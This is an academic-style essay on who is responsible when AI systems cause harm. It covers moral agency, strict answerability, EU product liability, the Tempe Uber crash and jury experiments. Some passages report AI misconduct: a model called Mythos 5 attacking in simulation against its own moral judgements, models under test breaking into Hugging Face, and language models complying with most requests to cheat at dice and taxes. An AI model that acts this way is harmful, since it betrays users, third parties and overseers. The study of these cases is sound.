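List thinks the argument that companies can be responsible extends in principle to AI systems. He describes a company as a kind of artificial intelligence that runs on people instead of electronics. If the right judgements and procedures can make an organisation responsible, he sees no reason why a machine's hardware should prevent it from being responsible too. But in 2021 he still saw a big gap between systems that pursue goals and systems that are moral agents.

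List (2025), in *Can AI systems have free will?*, addresses the control condition. He holds that a system has free will if we have good explanatory reasons to treat it as an agent that chooses between alternatives and whose beliefs and goals make the difference to what it does. A chess program does not qualify, because we can explain its moves equally well by describing it more simply as a set of rules. A more complex system might qualify, even if its underlying calculations are deterministic. But free will is not sufficient for responsibility. Great apes plausibly have it, yet we do not hold them morally responsible, because they largely lack the capacity for moral thought.

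According to Buddeberg, most philosophers deny that AI systems can currently be responsible, because they lack freedom, higher-level intentions and the ability to act for reasons. EMSNow's *Pusan National University Study Reveals Need for a Shared Responsibility* reports that the philosopher Hyungrae Noh gives a similar list of what AI systems lack, including consciousness, an understanding of what actions mean morally, and full control over behaviour. Companies are not conscious either, so anyone who blames companies cannot rule out blaming AI systems just because they lack consciousness.

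*A Moral Agency Framework for Legitimate Integration of AI in Bureaucracies* (2025) gives a reason to treat AI systems differently from companies. It argues that digital systems are too impermanent, and too entangled with the corporations behind them, for anyone to persuade or deter them. A company that harms patients will probably still exist months later, with money to compensate them and records to learn from. By then, the developer of the AI model involved may have replaced it, and the model ran as thousands of copies and never owned anything.

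Language models can now discuss right and wrong at length, so the gap that List saw in 2021 has narrowed in one respect. But a moral agent must also be guided by its judgements, and Mythos 5's attacks in simulation often contradicted its own answers about who would be harmed. This does not prove that the model lacks moral agency, because people also do things they believe to be wrong. However, a person who accepts criticism can change, while criticising a model in one conversation usually does not change its weights. Only further training by the developer would do that.

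Noh, drawing on Floridi, proposes spreading responsibility over people and machines. Programmers and users would have a duty to monitor AI systems, modify them and, when necessary, disconnect or delete them, even if nobody foresaw the harm. Sufficiently autonomous systems would share this duty. Giving people this duty is sensible and does not require finding a culprit. It is less clear what it means for a machine to have it. A system that stops when it detects harm is well designed, but calling this its duty adds little unless the system can be answerable for failing to stop. Otherwise the duty belongs to the developer, who has to find out why the system didn't stop.

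List proposes that regulators permit autonomous AI in high-stakes settings only if the system, or a legal representative who takes over its responsibility, is fit to bear that responsibility. *Autonomous Artificial Intelligence and Liability* objects that requiring moral machines is too onerous, and that transferring responsibility works only where there is already an independent case for holding a group responsible. The second objection seems right about blame, because signing a contract to pay for any harm its diagnostic system causes does not make a hospital blameworthy for that harm.

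Blaming the machine may also shield its makers, especially since people often do so readily. AIhub warns that explaining a failure by a system's "autonomous nature" diverts scrutiny from the human decisions about training, permissions and deployment. Making AI systems legal persons could have the same effect. *From Slaves to Synths?* (2026) points out that limited liability already encourages companies to take risks at other people's expense, and argues that a similar shield for AI would make this worse. A company could set up each AI agent as a separate legal person with 10,000 euros, and leave a patient who had lost a million euros to sue the agent. In *Moffatt v Air Canada*, discussed in *Law at the Speed of AI* (2026), a tribunal held the airline itself responsible for what its chatbot had told a customer.

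List shares this worry, though he also compares the makers of AI systems to the parents of adult children, as Sparrow does. But parents do not sell copies of their children or keep the power to rewrite their characters. As long as a developer sells copies of a model and can rewrite its character, the developer must answer for how it uses that power, even if the model is one day responsible too.

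## Answering and paying for harm without fault

Even a developer that took every reasonable precaution may owe something to the people its system harms. Philosophers usually approach this idea through Bernard Williams's example of a lorry driver who is sober, alert and obeying the rules when he kills a child who runs into the road. According to *Mind the Gap* (Goetze, 2022), Williams thought the driver's innocence did not remove "something special about his relation to this happening". Williams called the driver's feeling agent-regret, which is sorrow combined with the wish that one's own actions had not contributed. A passer-by may be just as horrified by the death but cannot feel agent-regret about it.

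If the driver put the death down to bad luck and carried on to his next delivery, most people would find him callous. Yet he is not to blame for the death, so whatever he owes the family must differ from what a guilty driver would owe.

### Owing an answer

Kiener thinks the lorry driver owes the family an answer. On his account of strict moral answerability, people are answerable for a harm if they caused or contributed to it and already had a duty to guard against harm of that kind. "Strict" means they need not have been at fault. Every driver has a duty to guard against hitting pedestrians, so the lorry driver meets both conditions.

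An eyewitness could tell the parents what happened, but only the driver can give his reasons for driving as he did and assure them that he took care. He might simply say that he did his best and that it was not enough. Kiener thinks the driver owes them this answer even if the police have already cleared him and the parents know it, so answering is more than a way of finding out who was at fault.

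The philosopher David Shoemaker disagrees, because he thinks people are answerable only for what reflects their judgement. The driver sees no good in hitting pedestrians and has no reason to drive differently in future, so on Shoemaker's view he has nothing to answer for.

Kiener's argument for strict answerability builds on the legal philosopher John Gardner, who held that a reason "does not evaporate" when someone fails to do what it favours, even if the failure was justified. It becomes a reason to do the next best thing. If a father has a reason to take his children to the beach today but doesn't do so, he should take them tomorrow, or else make it up to them in some other way or at least apologise. Kiener applies this to the driver:

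1. The driver had a duty to guard against hitting pedestrians.
2. He did all that anyone could reasonably expect, but the harm he was trying to prevent happened anyway.
3. The duty still matters after the accident, so he should now do the next best thing.
4. Dismissing the death as bad luck would show disrespect to the family and so harm them again.
5. Answering their questions avoids this and recognises that they have a claim on him, so it is at least part of the next best thing.

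The second step stretches Gardner's principle, which concerns reasons that people failed to conform to, because the driver did take care. The argument works better if it starts from his reason not to kill a child, which he failed to conform to through no fault of his own. Kiener presents his account as the best explanation of such cases, not as a proof. A rival explanation is that the accident gives the driver a new duty, but the parents could demand an answer from him either way.

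### Too many people to ask

Kiener next imagines that the lorry drives itself. Many people contributed to the accident, and each had their own duty. Engineers should have built in fail-safes, testers should have tried unusual situations, and interface designers should have made the warnings clear. The user should have stayed alert, and the executives should have kept commercial goals from overriding safety. Kiener considers all of them answerable for the accident, even if they all fulfilled these duties. A small contribution is enough to make someone answerable and, as with Carol and Dan, one person's contribution does not cancel another's. Kiener therefore finds an abundance of responsible people, whereas Matthias and Sparrow found none.

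He thinks there are too many people to hold them all answerable in practice, but that picking out a few would be arbitrary and unjust.

The abundance of responsibility depends partly on Kiener's assumption that everyone involved in developing or using an AI system has a duty to guard against harm it may cause. This is plausible for a tester, but less so for a contract worker who outlined pedestrians in ten thousand photographs without knowing what the work was for.

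The dilemma also seems less severe than Kiener suggests. If an answer can be as short as the driver's, three hundred people could each give one without much trouble. But the family could not find them all, and would learn little from hearing each one say they did their best. A company can gather the facts and send someone who knows them.

The choice of whom to ask doesn't have to be arbitrary either. Kiener says that people who contributed more may have a stronger duty to answer, and that it may be appropriate to ask them first. Being asked is also less of a burden than being punished. Singling people out becomes unjust when questions turn into accusations, for instance if newspapers name one blameless engineer and ignore her colleagues.

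### Whether an answer is enough

Some critics doubt that answerability without fault is a form of moral responsibility. Others accept that it is, but say that blame is still missing, so the responsibility gap remains. Kiener replies that a gap exists only where responsibility is both needed and absent. He argues that if people had a fair and workable way of holding one another answerable, they would no longer need blame in cases without fault. If asking someone to answer for a harm revealed that somebody had been careless, they could still blame that person.

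This is persuasive for the lorry driver, because it is hard to say what the parents would gain by blaming an innocent man. It is less persuasive for Sparrow's aircraft, because the soldiers' families may feel that a careful programmer's explanation is a poor substitute for punishing a pilot. Kiener can say that they are wrong to want someone to blame if nobody did wrong, but then his argument depends on blame being unnecessary, not on how many people can answer for the harm. It leaves the culpability gap open but gives a reason to worry about it less.

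### Taking responsibility

Perhaps people can make themselves responsible. The philosopher David Enoch holds that the lorry driver is not responsible immediately after the accident but can, and should, take responsibility by an act of will. In *Can We Bridge AI's Responsibility Gap at Will?* (2022), Kiener extended this idea to autonomous weapons, arguing that people in a suitable position can become responsible for the harm an AI system does simply by declaring that they are.

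People can take on a responsibility they didn't have before by declaring it, just as they can create a duty by making a promise. If a hospital director says, "I take responsibility for this misdiagnosis", the patient can then expect the director to explain it, make amends and try to prevent another. But the declaration cannot make the director deserve punishment if the misdiagnosis was nobody's fault.

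Kiener's later account makes the idea of volunteering for responsibility less mysterious. It holds that everyone who contributed was already answerable, and that a contributor who steps forward gives others permission to question them, so the questioning does them no injustice. This works only if the volunteer has something to answer for. A press officer who joined the company after the accident could volunteer, but would have no reasons of their own to give. Volunteering can also protect the guilty, for example if an executive takes "full responsibility" and the search for whoever ignored the warnings ends there.

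Goetze thinks computing professionals have a duty to take responsibility for the systems they build. In one of Goetze's examples, an angry child at a family dinner pours hot gravy into a cousin's lap. The parents didn't do it, but everyone expects them to apologise, make sure the cousin is unhurt and help clean up. If they only scolded the child, as a stranger at the next table might, they would seem not to understand what being a parent involves.

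Goetze calls the parents' relation to the child's act "moral entanglement". People are entangled with someone or something when it is unclear where their own agency ends and the other's behaviour begins. Dog owners can be entangled with their dogs, and employees with their company. The more important the connection is to a person's identity, the stronger the reasons to take responsibility, and a strong entanglement creates an obligation to do so.

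Developers' choices during training shape how a system behaves even if they don't determine it. Their profession also puts them in the best position to anticipate and correct harm. Goetze thinks that if an autonomous drone kills a child, its developers should help to make amends, explain what happened and change the system, or perhaps give up military work. They may also take some credit when a system does good, but they can't accept praise for their inventions while disowning the harm.

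If the duty depended on identity, an engineer who lives for her work would owe the child's family more than a colleague who built a similar part of the drone but sees it as just a job. What the family can demand should not depend on how an engineer sees her work. It should not depend on uncertainty either, because an engineer would still owe them an answer if perfect records showed exactly what she had contributed. Kiener's conditions avoid both problems because they are based on what people did and what they had a duty to prevent.

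The main example in *Responsibility Gaps and Black Box Healthcare AI* (Lang, Nyholm and Blumenthal-Barby, 2023) is a radiologist who thinks that a tumour may be malignant. An AI system with a better record than his classifies it as benign with high confidence, so he defers to it and does not recommend a biopsy. The tumour is malignant, and the patient dies because of the delay. Lang and colleagues think that opacity leaves four responsibility gaps in such cases, and that developers and hospitals should agree on how to divide the work of filling them.

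| Gap | What is hard to do | Who should take it on |
|---|---|---|
| Anticipatory | Foresee which patients the system will get wrong | Developers |
| Corrective | Prevent the same error from happening again | Developers |
| Explanatory | Tell patients how the system reached its result | Hospitals and their staff |
| Retrospective accountability | Answer and make amends for harm already done | Hospitals and their staff |

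Lang and colleagues call this shared responsibilization, and they want it to keep any one person from carrying the whole burden. They leave open whether it would suit other fields, such as self-driving cars. Correction matters to victims as well as to future patients. In 2012, a New York hospital sent home a 12-year-old boy who soon died of sepsis, and it then introduced stricter checks before discharging patients. Lang and colleagues think the hospital owed this change to the boy and his family.

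Lang and colleagues use Shlomo Cohen's idea of forced supererogation to explain why blameless people should take on responsibility. A supererogatory act goes beyond duty, so people can normally decline it without doing wrong. In a forced case, declining is wrong, but nobody deserves blame for it. Lang and colleagues add that hospitals choose to rely on a system they cannot understand. Refusing to use it would leave doctors with their own errors and biases, so every choice involves some ignorance, but the hospital still has to answer for the kind of ignorance it chose.

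One problem is that when nobody deserves blame for a wrong, the family has little to insist on. But on Kiener's account they can demand an answer, and a doctor who refuses to give one can deserve blame for refusing. Another problem is that Lang and colleagues identify responsibility gaps by what opacity may make impossible, and developers cannot take on a duty to do the impossible. They can only promise to keep looking for errors and to reduce them where they can.

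An apology for harm without fault also risks admitting fault. Lang and colleagues draft one in which the radiologist says he is sorry to have failed in his duty to ensure the patient's health. But if he was right to trust the system, he did not fail in any duty, and a lawyer might treat his words as an admission that he did. Lang and colleagues respond to the legal worry by saying that a more accurate system should mean fewer errors to sue over. That is true, but it doesn't help a doctor who is already being sued. The radiologist could instead explain why he relied on the system and say he is sorry for the harm this caused.

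### Why the law sometimes ignores fault

An apology does not pay for medical care or replace a lost income. To get compensation under ordinary negligence law, an injured person has to prove that somebody was careless. Under strict liability, the defendant must pay for certain kinds of harm whether or not it was careless. Goetze's examples are explosives, hazardous materials and damage done by livestock. Kiener's answerable driver can avoid blame by showing that he took care, but a strictly liable company cannot avoid paying that way.

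One rationale for strict liability is that, in fairness, whoever profits from a dangerous activity should bear its costs. A company can also insure itself more easily than an injured patient can, and it can spread the cost over its customers. The other main rationale is that strict liability affects how much people engage in a risky activity, as well as how carefully they do it.

For example, a medical chatbot might earn its maker 2 million euros a year while doing 3 million euros' worth of harm, even though the maker has taken every precaution worth its cost. Under a negligence rule, the company owes nothing and keeps offering the chatbot. Under strict liability, it must pay for the harm and loses 1 million euros a year, so it will withdraw the chatbot unless the company can make it safer. Withdrawing it is a good result if the company's profit reflects everything the chatbot is worth. But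 if patients also receive 4 million euros' worth of benefits a year that they do not pay for, the chatbot does 6 million euros' worth of good and 3 million euros' worth of harm, and withdrawing it makes people worse off overall.

Strict liability is particularly useful for opaque systems. Under a negligence rule, a company has a reason to run another month of tests only if a court would notice that it hadn't. With a neural network, judges may not know what those tests would have found. A strictly liable company has a reason to run them anyway, because it saves money whenever it prevents an injury.

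### The EU's new product rules

According to the European Commission's *Liability for defective products*, the EU adopted its rules on the subject in 1985 and updated them in 2024. ActuIA's *Agents IA* (2026) reports that member states have until 9 December 2026 to write the new Product Liability Directive, 2024/2853, into national law. The new directive applies to products placed on the market after that date, and the 1985 rules still cover older ones.

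The directive counts software as a product, including AI systems and programs that run in the cloud. It exempts free and open-source software developed or supplied outside a commercial activity. As ActuIA explains, a company that sells an AI agent under its own brand is liable for injuries the agent causes, even if the company was not at fault, so it cannot tell injured patients to seek compensation from whoever trained the model instead.

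An injured person still has to prove that the product was defective, that they suffered damage, and that the defect caused it. A product is defective if it lacks the safety that people are entitled to expect or that the law requires. Nobody has to show that the company was careless, but the court has to decide how safe the product should have been. If a chatbot fails once in a million conversations and people could not reasonably expect better, it may not be defective, and the patient it harmed would then get no compensation under the directive.

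Proving a defect in an opaque system could be very difficult, so the directive helps claimants. If a chatbot told a patient to take a dangerous dose, she would first present enough evidence to make her claim plausible, such as the conversation and her hospital records. The court could then order the company to disclose relevant evidence, such as its test results, as far as was necessary and proportionate. If the company did not disclose it, the court would presume that the chatbot was defective. It would presume the same if the chatbot did not meet mandatory safety requirements meant to prevent that kind of harm, or had obviously malfunctioned in normal use.

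Even if the company disclosed everything, the evidence might be too complex for the patient to interpret. If technical complexity made proof excessively difficult, she would need to show only that a defect was likely, or that it was likely to have caused her injury, and the court would presume the rest. The company could rebut these presumptions, but if nobody could explain why the chatbot had recommended the dose, the uncertainty would now tend to count against the company rather than the patient.

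The directive also gives companies defences, including one that generally lets a company avoid liability by proving that nobody could have discovered the defect, given the state of scientific and technical knowledge while the product was under its control. Countries may restrict this defence. Where it is available, a version of the knowledge condition still applies, but it concerns what anyone could have discovered, not what the company knew. A company whose chatbot swapped doses in bilingual hospital letters could hardly use the defence if it had never tested the chatbot on such letters.

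### Harm the directive does not cover

The directive covers death, physical injury, medically recognised psychological harm, damage to private property and the loss of private data, but not purely financial losses. Nadia could not use it to claim for the bakery she was unable to open, nor could a customer use it to recover money that an AI agent had lost. According to ActuIA, JPMorgan's customers bear the losses its AI agent makes.

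The directive would not have helped Hugging Face in July 2026 either, because companies cannot claim under it and OpenAI was still testing the models that broke in. Jahangir (2026), in *Is Europe Ready for Advanced AI?*, notes that recent incidents have intensified the debate about who is responsible for harm during testing.

Another proposal, the AI Liability Directive, would have covered some of these losses. It still required fault but made it easier to prove, partly by letting courts presume in some cases that a company's fault had led to an AI system's output. The European Commission proposed it in 2022 and withdrew it in 2025 as part of an effort to simplify EU law. Stanciuc (2026), in *Von der Leyen's centrist allies clash over AI liability rules*, reports that the European Parliament split over the issue in October 2026. Socialists and Greens called for new liability rules, and the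 Green member Kim van Sparrentak wanted them to cover testing and development. Arba Kokalari of the centre-right replied that the EU already has a full rulebook in its AI Act, parts of which are not yet in force.

The AI Act may well prevent some harm, but obeying it does not compensate a victim. Regulators can fine a company that breaks it, but the fine does not go to the patient. Kokalari's reply is therefore a stronger argument against adding more safety rules than against making companies pay for the harm they do.

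Members of the US Congress have also proposed new rules. Lori Trahan's draft CLAIM Act would make it easier for third parties to sue AI developers, as *Democrat rolls out AI liability proposal* (Wu, 2026) reported in October 2026. This might help a company in the position of Hugging Face, which was harmed by models that another company was testing. The following month, three members of the House published an outline of the Safe and Accountable Federal Evaluations of Artificial Intelligence (SAFE AI) Act. *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (Office of Congresswoman Sara Jacobs, 2026) said that the act would introduce civil penalties and emergency powers to stop dangerous models, and would let states adopt stronger protections.

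The SAFE AI Act was still a discussion draft in early December, according to *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026). Like two rival bills, it would create a regulator in the Commerce Department to set up evaluations of advanced AI.

### What money cannot do

Liability gives a company a reason to prevent harm only up to the amount it can pay. For example, a developer with assets of 1 billion euros might have a model with a one in a thousand chance of causing 50 billion euros of damage. The expected damage is 50 million euros, but the developer can lose only its assets, so its expected payment is 1 million euros. It therefore has a financial reason to consider only 2% of the expected harm. Compulsory insurance would help, because an insurer would want to inspect the model before covering it. But there are also limits to what insurers can pay, and a government has to prevent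 disasters that could exceed those limits rather than rely on compensation afterwards.

Paying for a harm is also different from acknowledging it. If the lorry driver's insurer sent the child's parents a cheque and he never spoke to them, they would still have good reason to feel insulted. A company can pay a patient while denying that its chatbot had anything to do with her injury. She may need the money more urgently than an explanation. Even after being paid, though, she can reasonably ask why the company thought the chatbot was safe enough to give advice about doses.

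Strict liability also treats careful and careless companies alike. If two companies' chatbots cause the same injury through similar defects, both may owe the same compensation, even if one tested its chatbot thoroughly and the other threw away a warning. Goetze points out that we cannot infer from strict liability whether someone deserves blame. Evidence that a court orders a company to disclose may show whether it was careful, but if the company settles before trial, the patient may never find out.

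## Whom people blame when AI is involved

When an AI system harms someone, people may blame the wrong person or only one of several people at fault. Psychologists study this by asking people whom they would blame, and court cases show whom prosecutors charge. Neither blame nor a criminal charge establishes who is responsible, but both affect the incentives of companies and their employees.

### The moral crumple zone

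*Moral Crumple Zones* (Elish, 2019) argues that when an automated system fails, the nearest human operator can end up taking the blame, even if that person had little control over the system. A car's crumple zone absorbs the impact of a crash to protect the driver, whereas a moral crumple zone protects the technology at the operator's expense.

One of Elish's examples is the partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in 1979. A valve jammed open and cooling water drained away, but the operators thought there was too much water and shut off the emergency pumps. Newspapers blamed human error, but the control room had no direct indicator of the water level in a crucial tank, and managers had ignored weeks of trouble with the clogged pipe that started the accident.

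Another example is Air France Flight 447, which crashed into the Atlantic in 2009, killing all 228 people on board. Ice had blocked the plane's airspeed sensors, so the autopilot handed control to the pilots, who raised the nose when they should have lowered it. American news reports focused on the pilots' mistakes, although Airbus already knew that the sensors could ice up and had begun replacing them. Under the certification rules, an autopilot counts as working correctly if it gives the pilot a specified amount of time to take over. Any failure after that looks like the pilot's fault, even though pilots lose skill and pay less attention when a computer does most of the flying.

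Operators do not always take the blame. After the Therac-25 overdoses, the press blamed a computer error. Elish notes that the technicians had no way of seeing the malfunction, and that the accidents became public almost two years after the first overdose, when investigators had already traced the fault to the manufacturer. Elish therefore expects moral crumple zones mainly right after a highly publicised accident. A few selected accidents can show how blame shifts, but not how common moral crumple zones are.

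### The crash in Tempe

On the evening of 18 March 2018, an Uber test car was driving itself through Tempe, Arizona, when it hit and killed Elaine Herzberg, who was pushing a bicycle across the road. Rafaela Vasquez sat in the driver's seat. Her job was to watch the road and take over if the system failed.

The National Transportation Safety Board, a federal agency that investigates accidents, reconstructed the last seconds before the collision in *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019).

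| Seconds before impact | Event |
|---|---|
| About 6 | Vasquez looks down |
| 5.6 | The car detects Herzberg but classifies her as a vehicle |
| 3.9 | The car leaves a bend, and an attentive driver could now see her |
| 1.2 | The software calculates that a collision is imminent and holds off braking for one second |
| About 1 | Vasquez looks up |
| 0.02 | Vasquez begins to steer away |

Uber's engineers had added the one-second delay to avoid hard braking at false alarms and to give the operator time to act. By the end of that second, braking could no longer prevent the crash, and the engineers had designed the software not to brake hard just to make a crash less severe. The software had also reclassified Herzberg several times and stopped using her earlier positions each time, so it never predicted that she would cross the car's path. It could not account for pedestrians crossing away from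 a crosswalk, although Uber trained its operators to expect this.

Uber had also switched off the Volvo's own emergency braking to avoid radar interference, and a few months before the crash it had cut the number of operators in each car from two to one. The NTSB concluded that people are very poor at watching an automated system for failures, and that Uber had not done enough about this risk. Cameras filmed the operators, but supervisors rarely looked at the recordings. When they did, between April 2017 and February 2018, they caught 18 operators breaking the rule against using phones. Fortune (2018) reported that days before Herzberg's death, a manager had warned top executives by email that the cars were "routinely in accidents".

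Vasquez had spent nearly a third of the trip looking down towards her phone, which was streaming a television show. The NTSB estimated that an attentive driver would have had two to four seconds to react, probably enough to avoid the crash or reduce the impact. It named Vasquez's failure to watch the road as the probable cause, and listed Uber's poor safety procedures, Herzberg's decision to cross there and Arizona's weak oversight as contributing factors. The NTSB does not assign blame, but readers can easily take "probable cause" to mean "the person at fault".

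The local prosecutors had worked with Uber before, so they passed the case to another county. That county's attorney, Polk (2019), found "no basis for criminal liability" for the company, without explaining why. Uber settled with Herzberg's family (Fortune, 2019). Prosecutors charged Vasquez with negligent homicide in September 2020, according to the Arizona State Law Journal's *Navigating Autonomous Vehicles Levels*.

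She pleaded guilty to endangerment in July 2023, and the judge sentenced her to three years of supervised probation. NHPR's *Backup driver of an autonomous Uber pleads guilty to endangerment* (2023) reports that her lawyers disputed the account of the phone, saying she had been looking at a work messaging program on a work phone while the show played on her own phone on the passenger seat. They also argued that Uber should share the blame for putting her in the car alone. The prosecutor replied that she "had one job and one job only", to keep her eyes on the road.

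Vasquez only partly fits Elish's description. She had enough control to prevent the death, and if she was watching television, she was at fault. She would be less to blame if she was reading messages from her employer. But Uber's managers also had control, since they could have kept the second operator or checked the recordings, and they knew that some operators used their phones, so they were also at fault, even if she was. It was unfair that only she faced criminal charges. A decision not to prosecute a company does not show that its managers were morally blameless.

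### Doctors who disagree with an AI

Doctors who work with AI face similar problems. Brown University's *Use of AI complicates legal liabilities for radiologists, study finds* (2025) describes an experiment led by Michael Bernstein, a radiology researcher there. More than 1,300 members of the public acted as jurors in two invented lawsuits against a radiologist. In one, the radiologist had missed bleeding in a stroke patient's brain. The researchers randomly varied whether the radiologist had used an AI system, whether the AI had found the problem, and whether participants learned how often the AI made mistakes.

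In the stroke case, the patient's injury was the same in every version, but the share of participants who sided with the patient changed. It was 56% when there was no AI, 50% when an AI had also missed the bleeding, and nearly 75% when the AI had found the bleeding and the radiologist had disagreed.

Jurors may have good reason to be harsher when the AI found the bleeding, because the radiologist had a warning and still got it wrong. But how serious the mistake is depends on how often the AI's warnings are right. Suppose an AI flags 100 scans and only ten show bleeding. A radiologist who correctly rejects all 90 false alarms but also rejects one real case has made one mistake in 100 flagged scans, and the jury hears only about that mistake. A radiologist who wants to avoid lawsuits therefore has a reason to agree with the AI too often, which could lead to unnecessary tests and treatment.

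Telling the jurors how often the AI's all-clear was wrong helped the radiologist. When the radiologist and the AI had both missed the bleeding, this information reduced the proportion of jurors siding with the patient from half to a third. Perhaps they inferred that such bleeding is hard to see. The result shows that information about a system can change how much people blame its user. It does not test Lima and colleagues' worry that explanations create scapegoats, because error rates are not explanations of individual outputs.

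Blame also depends on how the doctor works with the AI. In a later experiment with the same stroke case, reported in Radiology Business' *Medical malpractice and AI*, the AI flagged the scan as abnormal and the radiologist found no bleeding. 75% of mock jurors found the radiologist at fault when the radiologist had read the scan only once, after the AI had flagged it, compared with 53% when the radiologist had read it twice. The study did not explore the reasons, according to Penn State. A second reading may reflect real care, but hospitals might also adopt it as a formality that protects doctors in court and does little for patients.

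### Users, developers and machines

Studies of automated driving have produced mixed results. In 2020, Edmond Awad and colleagues found that when a human and an automated driver shared control of a car and both made mistakes, people blamed the machine less than the human. *Blaming the Machine, Billing the Victim?* (Nguyen, Xu and colleagues, 2026) contrasts this with a study by Matija Franklin and colleagues, in which people blamed automated drivers more than human ones. The results may be compatible, because dividing blame between two drivers in one car is a different task from comparing a self-driving car with a human driver in a similar accident.

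AI agents raise the further question of how much the user's instructions matter. In *Human Attribution of Causality to AI Across Agency, Misuse, and Misalignment*, Carro and Lagnado (2026) gave each of about 160 people in Britain and the United States one of three stories in which an AI stole money by hacking bank accounts. Participants rated the user and the AI on separate scales from 0 to 100.

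| What happened | Blame for the user | Blame for the AI |
|---|---|---|
| The user told the AI to make money by hacking accounts | 87 | 47 |
| The user told the AI to make money, and it chose hacking | 50 | 74 |
| The AI chose both the goal and the hacking | 49 | 73 |

It makes sense to blame the first user most, since that user asked for a crime. The third user's rating is more surprising, because that user had not asked for money. This looks like a moral crumple zone, but the AI was the only other party to blame in the stories. When Carro and Lagnado added a developer in another experiment, participants saw the developer as a major cause of the harm and the user as less of a cause, but their view of the AI's part did not change. In a further experiment, the AI gave the instructions and the human did the hacking. Participants considered humans a greater cause of the harm than AI systems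 in the same role.

An average rating for an AI can hide deep disagreement. *Agentive linguistic framing affects responsibility assignments toward AIs and their creators* describes an experiment in which people gave a company an average responsibility rating of 70 out of 100, its AI 49 and the patients 43. But the ratings for the AI clustered around 0, 50 and 100. Some participants apparently thought it could bear full responsibility, and others thought it could bear none.

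Courts cannot make an AI system pay, so any fault that jurors assign to it must be reassigned to another party. Nguyen and colleagues asked 199 Americans to act as jurors in two of four cases, which included a fake kidnapping that used a cloned voice and an unsafe weight-loss plan. Participants divided the fault among the victim, the user, the company that deployed the AI and the AI itself, and 36% gave the AI some of it. The researchers then told everyone that an AI cannot legally be at fault and asked them to divide the fault again.

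Some of the AI's share of the blame often went to the victim or the user. This happened in 27% to 73% of the cases where a participant had blamed the AI, depending on how the researchers calculated it. The range is wide partly because what counts as a shift is debatable. Suppose a juror gives the AI 30% of the fault, the company 50%, and the user and the victim 10% each. If the AI is removed and the others keep the same proportions, the victim's share rises to about 14%, even if the juror thinks no worse of the victim than before.

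The shift can still cost the victim money. In many American states, courts reduce compensation by the victim's share of the fault. On a loss of 100,000 dollars, the victim would be entitled to 90,000 if the company absorbed all of the AI's share of the fault, but only 75,000 if half of that share went to the victim. This seems unfair when the company could have changed or withdrawn the system and the victim could not.

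### Cheating through a machine

If people blame users less for vague instructions, dishonest users have a reason to be vague. *Delegation to Artificial Intelligence can increase dishonest behaviour* (Köbis, Rahwan and colleagues, 2025) tested whether people cheat more when a machine lets them avoid spelling out what they want. In the first of its 13 experiments, 597 people rolled a die ten times in private and received one cent for each point they reported. The researchers randomly assigned them to report the rolls themselves or to use a machine in one of three ways.

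About 95% of people were honest when they reported the rolls themselves. The share was about 75% when they had to tell the machine exactly what to report for each roll, about 50% when they trained it by choosing a set of example reports, and about 15% when they only set a dial between "maximize accuracy" and "maximize profit". Someone who turns the dial towards profit can avoid writing down a lie but can easily foresee a false report, so the vagueness of the instruction is a poor excuse.

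People did not seem to choose the machine as cover for cheating, though. In the second experiment, 801 participants could choose whether to delegate, and about half of those offered a machine did so, whichever kind it was. If they had been looking for an easy way to cheat, more should have delegated when offered the dial. The machine's design seems to have tempted people to cheat when they were already using it.

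Köbis and colleagues also asked 390 people to write instructions in ordinary language for both a human and a machine. In the die game, the researchers found no evidence that people asked machines to cheat more than they asked humans to. In a second game, where participants earned money and owed tax on it, they asked machines to cheat slightly more. On average, participants wanted machines to declare 82.9% of the income and humans to declare 85.0%.

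The agents' behavior differed much more than the instructions they received. Human agents carried out roughly 25% to 40% of the requests for full cheating, even though refusing cost them money. Language models carried out about 95% in the die game and 60% in the tax game. The models included GPT-4 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which developers have since replaced, so the figures may not apply to current models. The models' cheating fell most when the user's instructions ended by forbidding that specific kind of cheating. But a company that wants its staff to cheat is unlikely to add such a warning. Replacing employees with models that comply also removes people who might have refused to cheat or reported it.

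### What invented cases can show

The die game measured real behaviour, though for a few cents and with no risk of punishment. Most of the other experiments measured reactions to short stories, so participants learned at once facts that investigators may need months to establish. The NTSB, for example, took twenty months to publish its findings on the Tempe crash. Real jurors also hear witnesses, argue with one another and know that their verdict will affect someone's life.

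Blame also depends on which people a story includes, as Carro and Lagnado found when they added a developer. *The Double Standard of Ownership* suggests that participants may blame someone more when they have nobody to compare that person with. A researcher who asks only about the operator might therefore overestimate how harshly people judge operators.

Even a perfect survey would measure only what *AI involvement scenarios and perceived responsibility attribution* calls "perceived accountability". If nine out of ten people blamed only Vasquez, Uber's managers would still have had the power to put a second person in the car. Jurors who blame a radiologist for rejecting an AI's warning may be right, depending on how carefully the radiologist looked at the scan and how reliable the warnings were.

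In experiments, telling mock jurors the AI's error rate changed many of their verdicts, although the radiologist's actions were the same. Jurors who do not hear the error rate may therefore lack a fact they would consider important. Even without knowing which verdict is right, a hospital can record how often its AI raises false alarms and why a doctor rejected a particular warning, so that the doctor has evidence to offer if the case goes to court.

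## Dividing responsibility among developers, deployers and users

When an AI system does harm, everyone involved can usually say that someone else is responsible. *From liability gaps to liability overlaps* (Custers, Lahmann and Scott, 2025) describes engineers who say they only build the technology and others decide how to use it, and users who say they only used it as its makers intended. Both may be telling the truth, so dividing responsibility between them requires explaining why a share belongs to one party and not the other.

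### Five grounds for a share

Suppose a software company trains a language model, and a pharmacy chain uses it in an app that answers questions about medicines. A customer asks whether she can take two drugs together. The app wrongly answers yes, and she ends up in hospital.

People can share responsibility for an outcome because they controlled a choice that mattered. The developer chose how to train and test the model, the pharmacy chose to let it answer customers without a pharmacist, and the customer chose to follow its advice. People can also share responsibility because they knew of the risk. If the developer's tests showed that the model often missed dangerous drug combinations, the developer knew of a risk that the customer had no way to discover.

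People also have duties because of roles they have accepted. A customer who notices a wrong answer can choose whether to report it, but a pharmacist has to act, because the public relies on pharmacists for safe advice. Responsibility can also come from the ability to prevent or repair harm. The pharmacy can switch the app off tonight, but only the developer can retrain the model. Finally, responsibility can come from benefiting, as the developer and the pharmacy both do when they profit from the app. Benefit is also one of the rationales for strict liability.

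Custers and colleagues group the legal grounds into fault, prevention and benefit, and argue that all three assume some control. They add that nobody involved in a complex technology has complete control or a complete overview, but many have some.

Benefiting from a system is the weakest ground for blame. Someone who inherited shares in the software company yesterday will profit from the app but did nothing wrong. It is still reasonable for the company to pay the customer's hospital bill out of money that would have gone to its shareholders.

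### Giving up control for gain

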